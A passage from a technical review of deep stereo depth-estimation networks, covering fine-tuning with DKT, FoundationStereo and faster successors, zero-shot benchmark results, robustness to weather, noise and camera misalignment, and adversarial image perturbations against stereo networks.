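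Ordinary fine-tuning on Booster reduced the network's error on that dataset by a third but made the network useless on roads. Testing only on the target dataset would not reveal this failure. A delivery robot with a network fine-tuned on glass-fronted lobbies might pass every indoor test and then fail on the pavement outside.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues split the labelled pixels into those where the network's prediction before fine-tuning was within 3 pixels of the true disparity and those where it was not, then trained on each group separately. Training on KITTI with only the second group gave very high errors, 69.9% on ETH3D and 22.0% even on held-out KITTI images. These pixels contain what the network still has to learn, but training on them without the easier ones made it lose what it had already learned.

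Training only on the pixels where the network's predictions agreed with the true disparities still raised the ETH3D error, to 19.4%. Using the network's own predictions as labels instead left the ETH3D error at 3.3% and still reduced the KITTI error from 5.4% to 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network also overfits to fine details of the true disparities, even where its predictions were already nearly right.

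DKT addresses both problems with three copies of the network. One copy, the student, trains normally. Another never changes, so it preserves what the network knew at the start. The third is a running average of the student: after each step, its weights become *m* times their old value plus (1 − *m*) times the student's. Where the averaged copy is within 3 pixels of the true disparity, the student's label is a random mixture,

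label = α × true disparity + (1 − α) × predicted disparity,

with α drawn between 0 and 1 and the result kept within a pixel of the truth. Where the two differ by more, DKT sometimes ignores the true disparities, with a probability equal to the share of labelled pixels in disagreement. If 30% of the pixels disagree, there is a 30% chance that they play no part in that step. The frozen copy's predictions supply additional labels, except where they differ from the averaged copy's by 3 pixels or more.

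The method slightly reduces accuracy on the target dataset. On the KITTI 2015 leaderboard, the D1 error was 1.72% for IGEV-Stereo with DKT and 1.59% for the original. But on ETH3D, the version with DKT had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 24.3% for the original, so a ranking based only on KITTI would favor the less dependable version.

### How FoundationStereo works

A foundation stereo model is meant to work in any setting without fine-tuning. It is trained on very large, mixed datasets and often uses features from a single-image depth model. Later work most often uses FoundationStereo, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, as its reference.

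Its makers rendered a new dataset of about 1.1 million image pairs, roughly thirty times as many as Scene Flow, and trained on a mixture that includes it. Rendering helps most with materials that laser scanners measure badly, but rendered labels can be wrong. In *Lite Any Stereo V2*, Jing, Zuo and colleagues (2026) left out one rendered dataset partly because its disparities for transparent objects were inaccurate.

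FoundationStereo takes its features from Depth Anything V2, a network that learned from internet-scale image data to estimate depth from a single picture. One picture is not enough to determine absolute distance, but it contains many clues to relative distance, such as perspective, shading and the usual sizes of objects. A smaller convolutional network alongside it adapts its features to stereo matching. The resulting feature vectors describe what an image patch depicts as well as its appearance.

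The network then builds a cost volume at a quarter of the image's resolution. Earlier networks used either correlation or concatenation for this step, but this one uses both, computing the correlation separately for groups of feature entries. Two branches filter the volume. One uses three-dimensional convolutions, with each filter split into a part that works across the image and a part that works along the disparity axis. This lets the disparity part be long, so that widely separated disparity candidates influence each other without a large increase in memory. The other branch applies attention to the volume, which lets distant parts of the scene influence one another.

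The filtered volume gives a first disparity map, which a recurrent unit like RAFT-Stereo's then corrects step by step. The features bring in single-image knowledge at the start, so it affects every later step.

### Making it fast enough

FoundationStereo takes 496 milliseconds to process a quarter-size Middlebury image pair on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card, according to Wen and colleagues. A car at 80 km/h travels 11 m in that time. Fast-FoundationStereo takes 49 milliseconds, or about 1 m of travel, and 21 milliseconds with NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks.

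Wen and colleagues sped up each stage separately. They trained one small network to reproduce the features of the two networks that FoundationStereo runs side by side, a technique called distillation. For the filtering stage, they divided the original into blocks and designed many faster candidates to replace each one. With 8 blocks and 200 candidates per block, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many to train. So they trained each candidate separately to imitate its original block, measured how much error it added and how much time it saved, and calculated the best combination for a given time limit. In the refinement stage, they removed the least important parts and retrained the rest.

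The training data also included 1.4 million real stereo pairs from internet videos. Nobody had measured depth in these scenes, so FoundationStereo's depth estimates served as the labels. An automatic check compared the surface directions in each label with those from a single-image depth model run on the left image, and discarded pairs where the two differed too much.

Lite Any Stereo V2 was designed to be light rather than shrunk from a heavy model. It has no single-image depth model and filters the cost volume only with two-dimensional convolutions. Jing and colleagues trained it on 1.8 million rendered pairs, then trained it to produce the same features when they distorted the colours or blurred the images. Finally, they trained it on FoundationStereo's disparities for half a million real pairs. WAVE-Stereo also has no single-image depth model. At each refinement step, it shifts the right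 image's features by the current disparities and compares them with the left image's, so the remaining differences show where the estimate is wrong.

### Zero-shot errors and running times

No single published test includes all these networks, so the next table keeps results from three tests separate, and only rows from the same test are strictly comparable. One test comes from *PromptStereo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a refinement stage from part of a single-image depth model. Each value is the percentage of wrong pixels on a dataset that the network did not train on. The error thresholds are 3 pixels on KITTI, 1 on ETH3D and 2 on half-size Middlebury images. On KITTI, *PromptStereo* counts every error above 3 pixels, while the other two tests use D1.

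| Test | Network and training data | KITTI 2015 | ETH3D | Middlebury | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RAFT-Stereo, Scene Flow only | 5.45 | 2.29 | 8.41 | 360 ms |
| | PromptStereo, Scene Flow only | 4.39 | 1.30 | 3.76 | 360 ms |
| | PromptStereo, large mixed data | 3.27 | 0.79 | 2.21 | 360 ms |
| | FoundationStereo | 2.98 | 0.49 | 1.18 | not given |
| Wen and colleagues, RTX 3090 | RT-IGEV, Scene Flow only | 6.00 | 5.66 | 11.52 | 45 ms |
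| | RT-IGEV, same data as Fast-FoundationStereo | 4.00 | 5.05 | 7.82 | 45 ms |
| | FoundationStereo | 2.80 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 496 ms |
| | Fast-FoundationStereo | 3.25 | 1.22 | 2.20 | 49 ms |
| Jing and colleagues, H200 | FoundationStereo | 2.83 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 292 ms |
| | Fast-FoundationStereo, fastest version | 3.66 | 1.83 | 3.73 | 27 ms |
| | Lite Any Stereo V2, most accurate version | 3.31 | 1.83 | 3.71 | 15 ms |
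| | Lite Any Stereo V2, medium version | 3.61 | 2.59 | 5.47 | 8 ms |

The three research groups report nearly the same figures for FoundationStereo, which suggests that its results are reproducible. Figures for Fast-FoundationStereo differ because Wen and colleagues tested a slower version with eight refinement steps, while Jing and colleagues tested the fastest version, which has four. The claim that Lite Any Stereo V2 is both faster and more accurate than Fast-FoundationStereo holds only against the fastest version.

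Liu and colleagues used looser thresholds, 2 pixels on ETH3D and 3 on Middlebury, and measured timing on larger images of 1280 by 736 pixels, so their results are in a separate table. They tested the first version of Lite Any Stereo, not the second.

| Network | KITTI 2015 | ETH3D | Middlebury | Booster (over 2 px) | Time, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo | 2.88 | 0.38 | 1.69 | 4.35 | 1,852 ms |
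| Fast-FoundationStereo | 3.21 | 0.52 | 2.63 | 7.15 | 166 ms |
| Lite Any Stereo | 3.72 | 1.67 | 7.05 | 17.07 | 43 ms |
| WAVE-Stereo | 3.18 | 0.86 | 3.92 | 4.42 | 66 ms |

An H200 is a data-centre processor that no drone could carry. Jing and colleagues also timed the networks on an Orin NX, a small robot computer with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for FoundationStereo. At full power, the fastest version of Fast-FoundationStereo took 918 milliseconds, the most accurate version of Lite Any Stereo V2 took 344, and its medium version took 101. The medium version took 225 milliseconds when the board was limited to 10 watts. A small robot therefore cannot run the networks with the lowest errors, and a manufacturer cannot cite FoundationStereo's accuracy for a product that contains one of its faster successors.

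### How much of the gain comes from the data

PromptStereo offers the clearest comparison, because the network and test code stay the same while the training data change. Moving from Scene Flow alone to a large mixture that includes FoundationStereo's rendered images cut the error by a quarter on KITTI and by about 40% on Middlebury. The error fell most on Booster, which features glass and mirrors, from 12.1% to 3.7%.

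The same data do not help every network equally. RT-IGEV, a fast relative of IGEV-Stereo, was trained on the same images as Fast-FoundationStereo, including the labelled internet videos. Its KITTI error fell by a third, but its ETH3D error fell only from 5.66% to 5.05%, about four times that of Fast-FoundationStereo, which runs at nearly the same speed. The single-image features account for some of the difference. When Wen and colleagues left out the step that copies FoundationStereo's features, Fast-FoundationStereo's ETH3D error rose from 1.22% to 2.11%.

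Adding training pairs can increase a network's error. When Jing and colleagues added 1.4 million pairs from Stereo4D, a collection of internet stereo videos, to their half million real pairs, the error on Middlebury rose from 5.47% to 6.52%. With 3.6 million pairs from another source, it rose to 9.17%. They attribute this to low resolution, narrow variety and imperfect stereo quality. Wen and colleagues also used pairs from Stereo4D, but found that they helped every network they tried. The two results may be compatible because Wen and colleagues filtered out doubtful pairs, and two of the three networks they tested had otherwise trained only on Scene Flow, whereas Lite Any Stereo V2 already had a varied set of real images. The number of training pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will do in a new place.

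### Whether the problem is solved

A zero-shot test uses images that were not in the training data, but the training data may include similar scenes. PromptStereo's training data includes Virtual KITTI 2, which consists of rendered streets modelled on KITTI's recordings. More than a third of the half million real image pairs used to train Lite Any Stereo V2 come from DrivingStereo, a large driving dataset. A low error on KITTI is therefore good evidence that the network works with another car's cameras on ordinary roads in fair weather, but weak evidence that it works in a mine, an orchard or the inside of the body, none of which appears in the four standard test sets.

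FoundationStereo makes more errors on newer images of similar scenes. Wang and colleagues included 24 indoor scenes that the Middlebury team photographed in 2021 with a mobile device on a robot arm, and these images are less exactly rectified. The model was wrong at 3.65% of the pixels visible in both images, compared with 1.18% on the older Middlebury scenes. The subject matter is much the same, so the difference is more likely due to the camera than the content. Jing and colleagues report that FoundationStereo's D1 error rate on DrivingStereo reaches 27% in rain.

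The standard test sets are also too small to reveal rare failures. An average error of 1.1% over Middlebury's 15 images could mean that every image has a few bad pixels, or that 14 are perfect and one is wrong over a sixth of its area, which might be a whole doorway. If a network makes no gross error in any of ETH3D's 27 scenes, the true share of scenes with a gross error could still be as high as 10%, with 95% confidence, even if those scenes were a random sample of the places where the network will work. The limit is 1.5% for KITTI's 200 scenes and 18% for Middlebury's 15. All of these limits are too high for a robot that passes through hundreds of scenes a day.

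Stereo networks have improved on scenes with reflective and transparent surfaces. In Wang and colleagues' test on Booster, which contains such scenes, PromptStereo has the lowest error, at 3.7%, followed by FoundationStereo at 5.2%. RAFT-Stereo trained on Scene Flow has an error of 16.4%. However, these percentages cover whole images, including the ordinary walls and tables around the glass, and the images are at a quarter of the original resolution, where an error of 2 pixels corresponds to 8 at full size. Jing and colleagues report that their networks and existing ones still fail in scenes with strong reflections, transparent surfaces or severe changes of light, which they describe as an open problem.

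### When appearance and geometry disagree

Single-image features help because a scene's appearance usually agrees with its geometry. A large mural of a street is an exception, because it suggests depth where the two cameras correctly measure a flat wall. The reverse happens with a glass door, whose appearance can reveal a surface that stereo matching misses.

PromptStereo's first step shows how the two sources could conflict. The network takes an initial disparity *d*₀ from matching and a disparity *d*ₘ from the single-image model, which it rescales to the same range. It combines them as

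d = c × d₀ + (1 − c) × dₘ,

where *c* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far the network trusts the match at that pixel. Take the robot from before, for which *fB* is 84 pixel-metres, and put the mural 3 m away, so that the correct disparity is 28 pixels. Suppose that the single-image model interprets part of the painted street as 21 m away, which corresponds to 4 pixels. If *c* is 0.9, the combined disparity is 25.6 pixels and the wall appears at 3.3 m. If *c* is 0.5, it is 16 pixels and the wall appears at 5.3 m.

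This is only the starting estimate, and the refinement steps may correct it. A mural also has plenty of texture, so *c* should be high. The risk is greatest where the appearance is misleading and the match is also weak, as with a glossy photograph or a dim screen. Older networks faced this risk too, since GC-Net used its knowledge of cars to override reflections in a windscreen. Newer networks have stronger learned expectations, however.

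The standard test sets cannot show how often this happens, because appearance is a good guide to depth in most of their scenes. Training may make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues discarded internet pairs on which stereo and single-image depth disagreed, which removed many faulty labels but would also remove a correctly measured mural. They describe another network, Stereo Anywhere, as robust where either kind of cue fails on its own, so designers are aware of the danger. A useful test would show a network flat pictures of deep scenes, at several distances and in poor light, and compare its error with that of a similar network without the single-image features.

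### A 98% error rate on ETH3D

Published error rates can also be wrong because of how the network was tested. A 2025 study of stereo networks for forestry reports a D1 of 98% for RAFT-Stereo on ETH3D, which would mean that the network gets almost every pixel wrong on ordinary buildings, rooms and outdoor scenes.

Lipson and colleagues report an error rate of 2.4% for their RAFT-Stereo model on the ETH3D leaderboard, counting every error above 1 pixel. By the same measure, Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report 2.29% for the version trained on Scene Flow, and Wang and colleagues report 2.61% when they include pixels that only one camera can see. D1 counts only errors above 3 pixels, so it would have to be lower on the same images with the same weights.

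The test set-up is therefore a much more likely cause than the design of the network. The test may have used the wrong weights, since several versions circulate under the same name. But Zhang and colleagues measured an ETH3D error of 40% for RAFT-Stereo with its developers' KITTI weights and 89% after fine-tuning on Booster, both below 98%. A mistake that affects almost every pixel, such as reading the disparities with the wrong sign, would produce an error that high. The sign is easy to get wrong with a network adapted from optical flow, where a shift to the left is normally negative.

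In a smaller anomaly, Wen and colleagues list identical error rates on KITTI 2012 and KITTI 2015, to two decimal places at all four thresholds, for BANet-2D, a fast network trained on Scene Flow. This is probably a copying mistake. Anyone choosing a network for a forest or a street should first reproduce a known result with the exact weights and software the machine will use. An error rate of 98% is easy to notice, but a fault that raised the rate from 2% to 6% could be mistaken for an ordinary effect of unfamiliar scenes.

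## Weather, sensor noise and misaligned cameras

Most of the error rates cited so far come from clean images taken in fair weather by carefully aligned cameras. Outdoors, a stereo network has to work in rain, at night and through dirty lenses, with cameras on a mounting that bends with heat and vibration. Noise and bad weather make the correct match harder to find. If a camera turns slightly, the network may still find matches easily but get every distance wrong.

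### DispBench

DispBench, a benchmark by Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, tests four stereo networks, including the transformer STTR and older convolutional networks. It degrades images from the rendered FlyingThings3D set and KITTI 2015 with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, coarse pixels and JPEG compression. Both images in a pair receive the same kind and severity of corruption. DispBench also runs adversarial tests, which use full knowledge of a network to compute the image changes that increase its error most.

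At worst, noise raised a network's mean error to about 100 pixels. That is less accurate than ignoring the images and always guessing 95.5 pixels, which could never be wrong by more than 95.5 pixels if the true disparities lie between 0 and 191.

STTR had a lower error than the convolutional networks on clean FlyingThings3D images but a higher error under the weather corruptions, so choosing a network by its error on clean images would have led to the wrong choice for bad weather. STTR possibly did worse because it compares pixels along whole rows, where a snowflake has many false matches. None of the four networks is a foundation stereo model, and these newer models may behave differently.

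### Why corruption is different for stereo

The 15 corruptions were originally a test for image classifiers, which look at one picture at a time. A stereo network depends on two pictures agreeing, and real weather affects that agreement in ways that a painted overlay may not. Fog is the clearest case. The standard formula for the brightness *I'* of a point in fog is

I' = I × t + L × (1 − t), where t = exp(−Z × ln 20 / V).

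Here *I* is the point's brightness in clear air, *L* is the brightness of the sky, *Z* is the distance and *V* is the visibility range, the distance at which a twentieth of the original contrast remains. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with a visibility range of 45. If the unit is metres, 51% of the contrast remains at 10 m and under 4% at 50 m. Two patches of a car that differ by 50 grey levels in clear air would differ by about 26 levels at 10 m and by only 2 at 50 m, where sensor noise can easily hide the difference. Fog therefore removes texture at the distances where a matching error causes the largest depth error. Both cameras are almost equally far from each point, so they record nearly the same haze.

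Fog painted at equal strength over the whole picture obscures near and far objects equally, unlike real fog. A real snowflake 2 m from KITTI's cameras has a disparity of about 195 pixels, but a flake painted at the same position in both images has zero disparity, as if it were infinitely far away. Flakes scattered separately in each image have no true match. DispBench's rule of equal corruption at equal severity allows both methods, though neither reproduces what two cameras would record in a snowstorm. Noise is easier to imitate because it is independent in each real sensor.

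Dirt or glare on one lens disrupts matching between the two images. Suppose a raindrop covers columns 600 to 660 of the right image. Where the background has a disparity of 8 pixels, the drop hides the matches for columns 608 to 668 of the left image. Where a near object has a disparity of 40, it hides the matches for columns 640 to 700. The location of the damage in the disparity map therefore depends on depth, and the left image shows no sign of it. An attacker could produce the same effect deliberately.

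### RobustSpring

Oei and colleagues designed their 20 corruptions with these problems in mind and applied them to 1,000 stereo pairs from Spring, a set of computer-animated scenes. Rain and snow are particles that move through the three-dimensional scene, so each camera records them from its own position. Frost forms a different pattern on each lens, and every image has its own noise. The true depths for these scenes are not public, so the team estimated them with another network, whose mean error on Spring's validation scenes was 1.09 pixels.

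The benchmark measures how much a network's predicted disparities change when the images are corrupted, without comparing them with ground truth. This separates stability from accuracy, but a network that always output the same disparity would get a perfect score. The table gives the mean change in pixels for four networks trained on Scene Flow, along with their mean error on clean images. ACVNet, LEAStereo and GANet build and filter a cost volume.

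| | RAFT-Stereo | ACVNet | LEAStereo | GANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Change with brightness | 2.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Change with defocus blur | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Change with impulse noise (random black and white pixels) | 21.2 | 53.1 | 85.2 | 38.9 |
| Change with rain | 79.4 | 12.9 | 22.1 | 26.5 |
| Change with snow | 51.3 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

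Noise again caused very large errors, which supports DispBench's main finding with different networks and images. No network was the most stable in every condition. RAFT-Stereo withstood noise best of the four but was by far the worst in rain. It has no maximum disparity, which may explain why its errors in rain were so large. In fog, its disparities changed by only 1.6 pixels, compared with 9.7 for GANet and 14.3 for LEAStereo.

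Frost changed RAFT-Stereo's disparities by 18.8 pixels, over seven times as much as defocus blur, although both corruptions altered the images by a similar amount. The different frost patterns on the two lenses may explain part of this gap. The false texture in the frost probably matters too, because motion blur also differs between the views but changed the disparities by only 2.3 pixels.

The Gaussian noise in this benchmark is far stronger than the noise in ordinary daytime driving images. Its standard deviation is 0.115 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 29 of 255 grey levels. Oei and colleagues estimated values between 2.4 and 3.5 for the noisiest tenth of KITTI's images. Night images can be much noisier than KITTI's, but an error of 85 pixels under the benchmark's noise does not predict the error for a car in daylight. For most networks the team tested, stability under artificial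 noise carried over to the noisy KITTI images, but these were optical flow networks, not stereo networks.

### Stereo networks in real rain, fog and snow

Images of real weather are a better guide to outdoor use. *RobuSTereo* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks on the images that DrivingStereo's makers sorted by weather. None of the networks had been trained on DrivingStereo. The table shows D1, as a percentage, for six of them. StereoAnything and MonSter were trained on large mixtures of rendered and real images and count as foundation stereo models.

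| Network | Sun | Cloud | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, Scene Flow only | 27.5 | 31.0 | 58.0 | 50.9 |
| IGEV-Stereo, Scene Flow only | 5.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Selective-IGEV, Scene Flow only | 4.3 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| StereoAnything | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| MonSter | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| RobuSTereo, trained on generated weather | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The foundation models are far more accurate than PSMNet, but rain still raises their error by half or more compared with sun. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 27% error that Jing and colleagues report for FoundationStereo in DrivingStereo's rain. Image size could explain part of the gap, since D1's 3-pixel threshold is more lenient on smaller images. The 5% figure for rain is optimistic until someone tests all these models on the same rainy images at the same size.

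Wet roads cause some of the errors because they reflect the scene, as mirrors and polished floors do. If a patch of road 10 m ahead reflects the lights of a car 30 m ahead, the road's correct disparity in KITTI's cameras is 39 pixels, but the reflection matches at about 13. A network that matches the reflection places that patch about 30 m away, which looks like a hole in the road.

Wang and colleagues also used SeeingThroughFog, a driving dataset with harsher weather. StereoAnything's D1 was 16% in light fog, 22% in rain, 27% in dense fog and 29% in snow. Its mean error in dense fog was 6.1 pixels. With KITTI's cameras, underestimating disparity by that much would place a car 20 m away at 29 m. The test has no clear-weather images, so it cannot separate the effect of the weather from that of the cameras and roads. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the laser scanner that measured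 the reference depths. Wang and colleagues point out that these scanners perform poorly in bad weather.

RobuSTereo's low error comes partly from its training images. Wang and colleagues used an image-generating model to repaint ordinary street scenes as rainy, foggy or snowy while keeping their depth. The model would put different puddles and reflections in the two views if it generated them freely, so an extra step makes similar patches in the two images agree. StereoBase, an existing network, had a D1 of 2.1% over all four weather conditions when it trained on these consistent pairs. Its D1 was 6.0% when it trained on pairs made without the extra step, the same as when it trained only on Scene Flow's images of floating objects.

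Much of the improvement, however, came from training on ordinary road images. Training StereoBase on KITTI's normal images instead of Scene Flow lowered its error on DrivingStereo's rainy images from 8.6% to 2.9%, and the generated weather lowered it further to 2.2%.

DrivingStereo's weather categories do not include night, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address in *RoSe*, along with rain and fog, using a network that learns without measured depths. Such networks usually shift the right image by the predicted disparities and train on the remaining difference from the left image. In the dark or in rain, corresponding pixels may look different even when the disparity is right, which makes this difference an unreliable training signal. The team generated bad-weather and night versions of clear image pairs and trained the network to predict the same disparities for both. It did better than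 earlier networks of this type. The team also warns that large pretrained vision models, a common source of single-image features, deteriorate in low light and bad weather. Foundation stereo models that depend on such features may share this weakness.

### What simulated weather can predict

Real weather data are expensive, so it matters whether artificial corruptions can replace them. DispBench's evidence that these corruptions reflect the effects of real weather comes from a different task, image segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel as road, car, sky and so on. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared each segmentation network's score on the 15 corruptions, at medium severity, with its score on photographs of streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

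The correlation between networks' performance under artificial corruptions and in real conditions was 0.76 for the average over all 15 corruptions and 0.87 for snow. It was only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. The artificial tests therefore account for 12% of the variance between networks in fog and 7% at night (the squared correlations). Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

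The high correlations may not hold for stereo, because they were measured on segmentation networks, which use one image and so are unaffected when an overlay is inconsistent between two views. A high correlation also means only that the networks rank similarly in artificial and real snow, not that their error rates are similar. If every network made twice as many errors in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

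DispBench is more pessimistic about rendered scenes, concluding that corrupted synthetic images, and therefore simulators, cannot stand in for real conditions. The evidence for this is thin because only two architectures were available for comparison on KITTI. With two networks, the rankings on rendered and real images would differ half the time by chance alone. The KITTI images also had artificial corruptions, and FlyingThings3D's floating objects are a poor substitute for a driving simulator. A fair test would compare the errors of a dozen networks, including foundation models, in simulated and real rain on similar roads.

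### A camera that turns by 0.05 degrees

In production vehicles, vibration, heat and the settling of parts cause the alignment of the cameras to drift, according to *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Very small movements matter. Suppose two screws 5 cm apart hold the right camera of KITTI's pair, and one screw shifts by 0.04 mm. The camera then turns sideways by about 0.05 degrees, a rotation known as yaw. In the middle of the image, every disparity changes by

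f × tan(0.05°) = 721 × 0.00087 ≈ 0.63 pixels.

A car 50 m away should have a disparity of 7.79 pixels. If a camera's rotation reduces this to 7.16 pixels, the car appears to be 54.4 m away. The same rotation in the opposite direction makes it appear 46.3 m away. The depth error is about 0.7 m for a car at 20 m, and a car at 80 m can appear 12 m too far away. Towards the sides of the image, the shift in disparity grows from 0.63 to about 1.1 pixels.

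Putting this shift into the formula for depth error gives a simple rule. For a yaw error of δ radians,

depth error ≈ Z² × δ / B.

The depth error caused by yaw misalignment between the cameras does not depend on focal length, so using cameras with more pixels does not reduce it. For a given yaw error and distance, only a wider baseline does. On the mobile robot with a 12 cm baseline, a yaw error of 0.05 degrees changes the estimated distance to an obstacle 10 m away by more than 0.7 m.

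A wider baseline makes the cameras harder to keep aligned, because they sit on a longer and more flexible structure. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) plots the angles between two cameras mounted 1.2 m apart on a car on the highway, and they vary significantly from one frame to the next. Calibrating the cameras once a day, as KITTI's makers did, cannot correct for movement that fast.

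Yaw misalignment is especially dangerous because the network is unlikely to detect it. Matching points stay on almost the same row, with a vertical displacement of at most 0.14 pixels in the corners of a KITTI image. The network therefore matches them as easily as before and produces a sharp, plausible disparity map that gives wrong distances.

### Vertical offsets and late exposures

If one camera tilts up or down, matching points no longer lie on the same image row, which is the only row that RAFT-Stereo and most other stereo networks search. A small vertical offset does not change the disparity on a vertical edge, such as a lamp post, because the edge looks the same one row up. On an edge that slopes at 45 degrees, an offset of one pixel changes the disparity by one pixel. On an edge within 10 degrees of horizontal, such as a kerb seen from the side, the same offset changes the disparity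 by more than 5 pixels.

*Robust Uncalibrated Stereo Rectification with Constrained Geometric Distortions (USR-CGD)* (2016) gives a mean vertical error below half a pixel as the minimum requirement for matching along rows. With KITTI's cameras, a tilt of 0.05 degrees exceeds this limit. Networks may tolerate somewhat more, since RAFT-Stereo's training included slightly misaligned images. But FoundationStereo's error on Middlebury's less exactly rectified 2021 images was three times its error on the older ones, so the tolerance is probably limited.

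The depth formula also assumes that both cameras take their pictures at the same instant, as *MorphEyes* notes. Suppose the right camera is 10 milliseconds late and a car 30 m away crosses the road at 10 m/s. The car moves 10 cm between the two pictures, which changes its disparity by 2.4 pixels. It then appears to be 37 m away if it is moving right, or 25 m away if it is moving left. The relative error in disparity is the distance moved divided by the baseline, here 19%, and again does not depend on how far away the car is.

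A turning robot has the same problem even if nothing around it moves. At 30 degrees per second, the mobile robot turns 0.3 degrees in 10 milliseconds. An obstacle 5 m away appears at 4.1 m when the robot turns right and 6.4 m when it turns left. Engineers usually calibrate stationary cameras, so good calibration does not reveal this fault.

### Recalibrating while the machine is moving

The oldest sign of misalignment is a drop in the number of matches, because stereo algorithms find fewer when the image rows no longer line up. *Correcting Decalibration of Stereo Cameras in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) uses this sign, and so does *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*. The latter shifts the left image up or down by whole pixels, runs a simple block-matching algorithm at each offset, and keeps the offset with the most valid matches. Whole-pixel steps can leave an error of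 up to half a pixel, which is right at the limit of what matching along rows can tolerate. The method also needs a matcher that rejects doubtful pixels. Most stereo networks output a disparity at every pixel, so a vehicle that uses one would have to run a second algorithm to count matches.

Other methods estimate the rotation between the cameras directly. Some compare a small number of distinctive points, which tend to cluster in a few parts of the image. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* uses auto-calibration software from the company NODAR, which processes every pixel and is fast enough to follow vibration from frame to frame. The software needs only the camera images, not a motion sensor. *TESO* (2026) tracks the essential matrix, which describes the rotation between the cameras and the direction from one to the other. *StereoGeo* (Meddour, Macario Barros and Gouy-Pailler,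 2026) trains a network to estimate the focal lengths and relative position of the cameras without a calibration pattern.

Researchers often judge recalibration by how well the image rows line up afterwards. This is a weak test, because a yaw error that shifts a car's estimated position by 4 m barely disturbs the rows. *Beyond Row Alignment* (2026) therefore also reports errors in the estimated rotation and in the direction between the cameras. It also requires the software to calculate depth with the focal length of the newly rectified images. If recalibration shrinks the images by 2% and the software keeps the old focal length, every distance comes out 2% too long, even though the rows line up perfectly.

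## Small image changes computed to mislead the network

Someone who has a copy of a stereo network can calculate which change to the images will cause the largest errors, and that change may be too faint to see. Unlike the effects of weather, noise or misaligned cameras, it is tailored to the network. In 2020, Wong and colleagues published what they believe to be the first study of such attacks on stereo networks. They made three networks fail almost completely on ordinary driving images, but this does not show whether anyone could do the same to a moving car.

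### How to compute the change

Training a network depends on gradients. For each weight, the software calculates how quickly the error rises or falls as that weight changes. The same calculation works for pixels, and gives the direction in which to change each brightness value so that the error in the disparities increases. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised for image classifiers, moves every value in its harmful direction by the same small amount ε. For a stereo pair *x*_L and *x*_R, a network *f* and true disparities *d*, the changes are

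v_L = ε × sign(∂E/∂x_L) and v_R = ε × sign(∂E/∂x_R), where E = error(f(x_L, x_R), d).

Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of ε = 0.02 allows each value to change by about 5 of 255 grey levels.

A single step works best if the error keeps rising at the same rate, which it rarely does. The iterated method takes many small steps of size α, recalculates the gradient after each one, and trims any change that exceeds the limit:

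v ← clip(v + α × sign(∂E/∂x), −ε, ε).

Wong and colleagues used 40 steps. Their version with momentum, which averages the gradient over earlier steps, worked about equally well. Agnihotri and colleagues include two further variants in DispBench. PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random change within the limit instead of from the original images. CosPGD also gives more weight to pixels where the network's output is still close to the truth.

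### Three networks on KITTI

Wong and colleagues attacked PSMNet, DeepPruner and AANet on 40 KITTI 2015 image pairs, which they reduced to 256 by 640 pixels to save computing time. PSMNet builds its cost volume by concatenation, while the other two compare features explicitly. The table gives D1 as a percentage.

| Network | Original images | One step, ε = 0.002 | One step, ε = 0.02 | Iterated, ε = 0.02 |
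|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.27 | 38.11 | 97.33 | 100 |
| DeepPruner | 1.15 | 5.93 | 59.86 | 100 |
| AANet | 1.33 | 4.18 | 42.09 | about 87 |

The smaller limit is half a grey level, less than the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record, yet changes within it made PSMNet wrong at more than a third of pixels. Changing only the left image, in a single step at the larger limit, raised PSMNet's error to 97%.

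At the smaller limit, most of the damage was in areas such as sky, foliage and uniform surfaces, where the network has to fill in the depth. At the larger limit, the iterated attacks also corrupted well-textured areas. Cars and people often kept their shapes in the disparity map but appeared at the wrong distance.

The errors on textured surfaces matter more because the altered images still contained enough information to find the correct match. Suppose the correct match for a pixel has the same brightness in both images, and a wrong candidate differs by 50 grey levels. An attack that changes each value by up to 5 levels can at worst make the correct match differ by 10 and the wrong one by 40, so a simple comparison of brightness would still choose correctly. The network's errors on these surfaces therefore cannot be explained by ambiguity in the scene.

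Changes computed for one network also harmed the others, though much less. The next table gives D1 for the iterated attack at ε = 0.02.

| Changes computed for | Tested on PSMNet | Tested on DeepPruner | Tested on AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| DeepPruner | 31.2 | 100 | 5.8 |
| AANet | 48.1 | 22.3 | about 87 |

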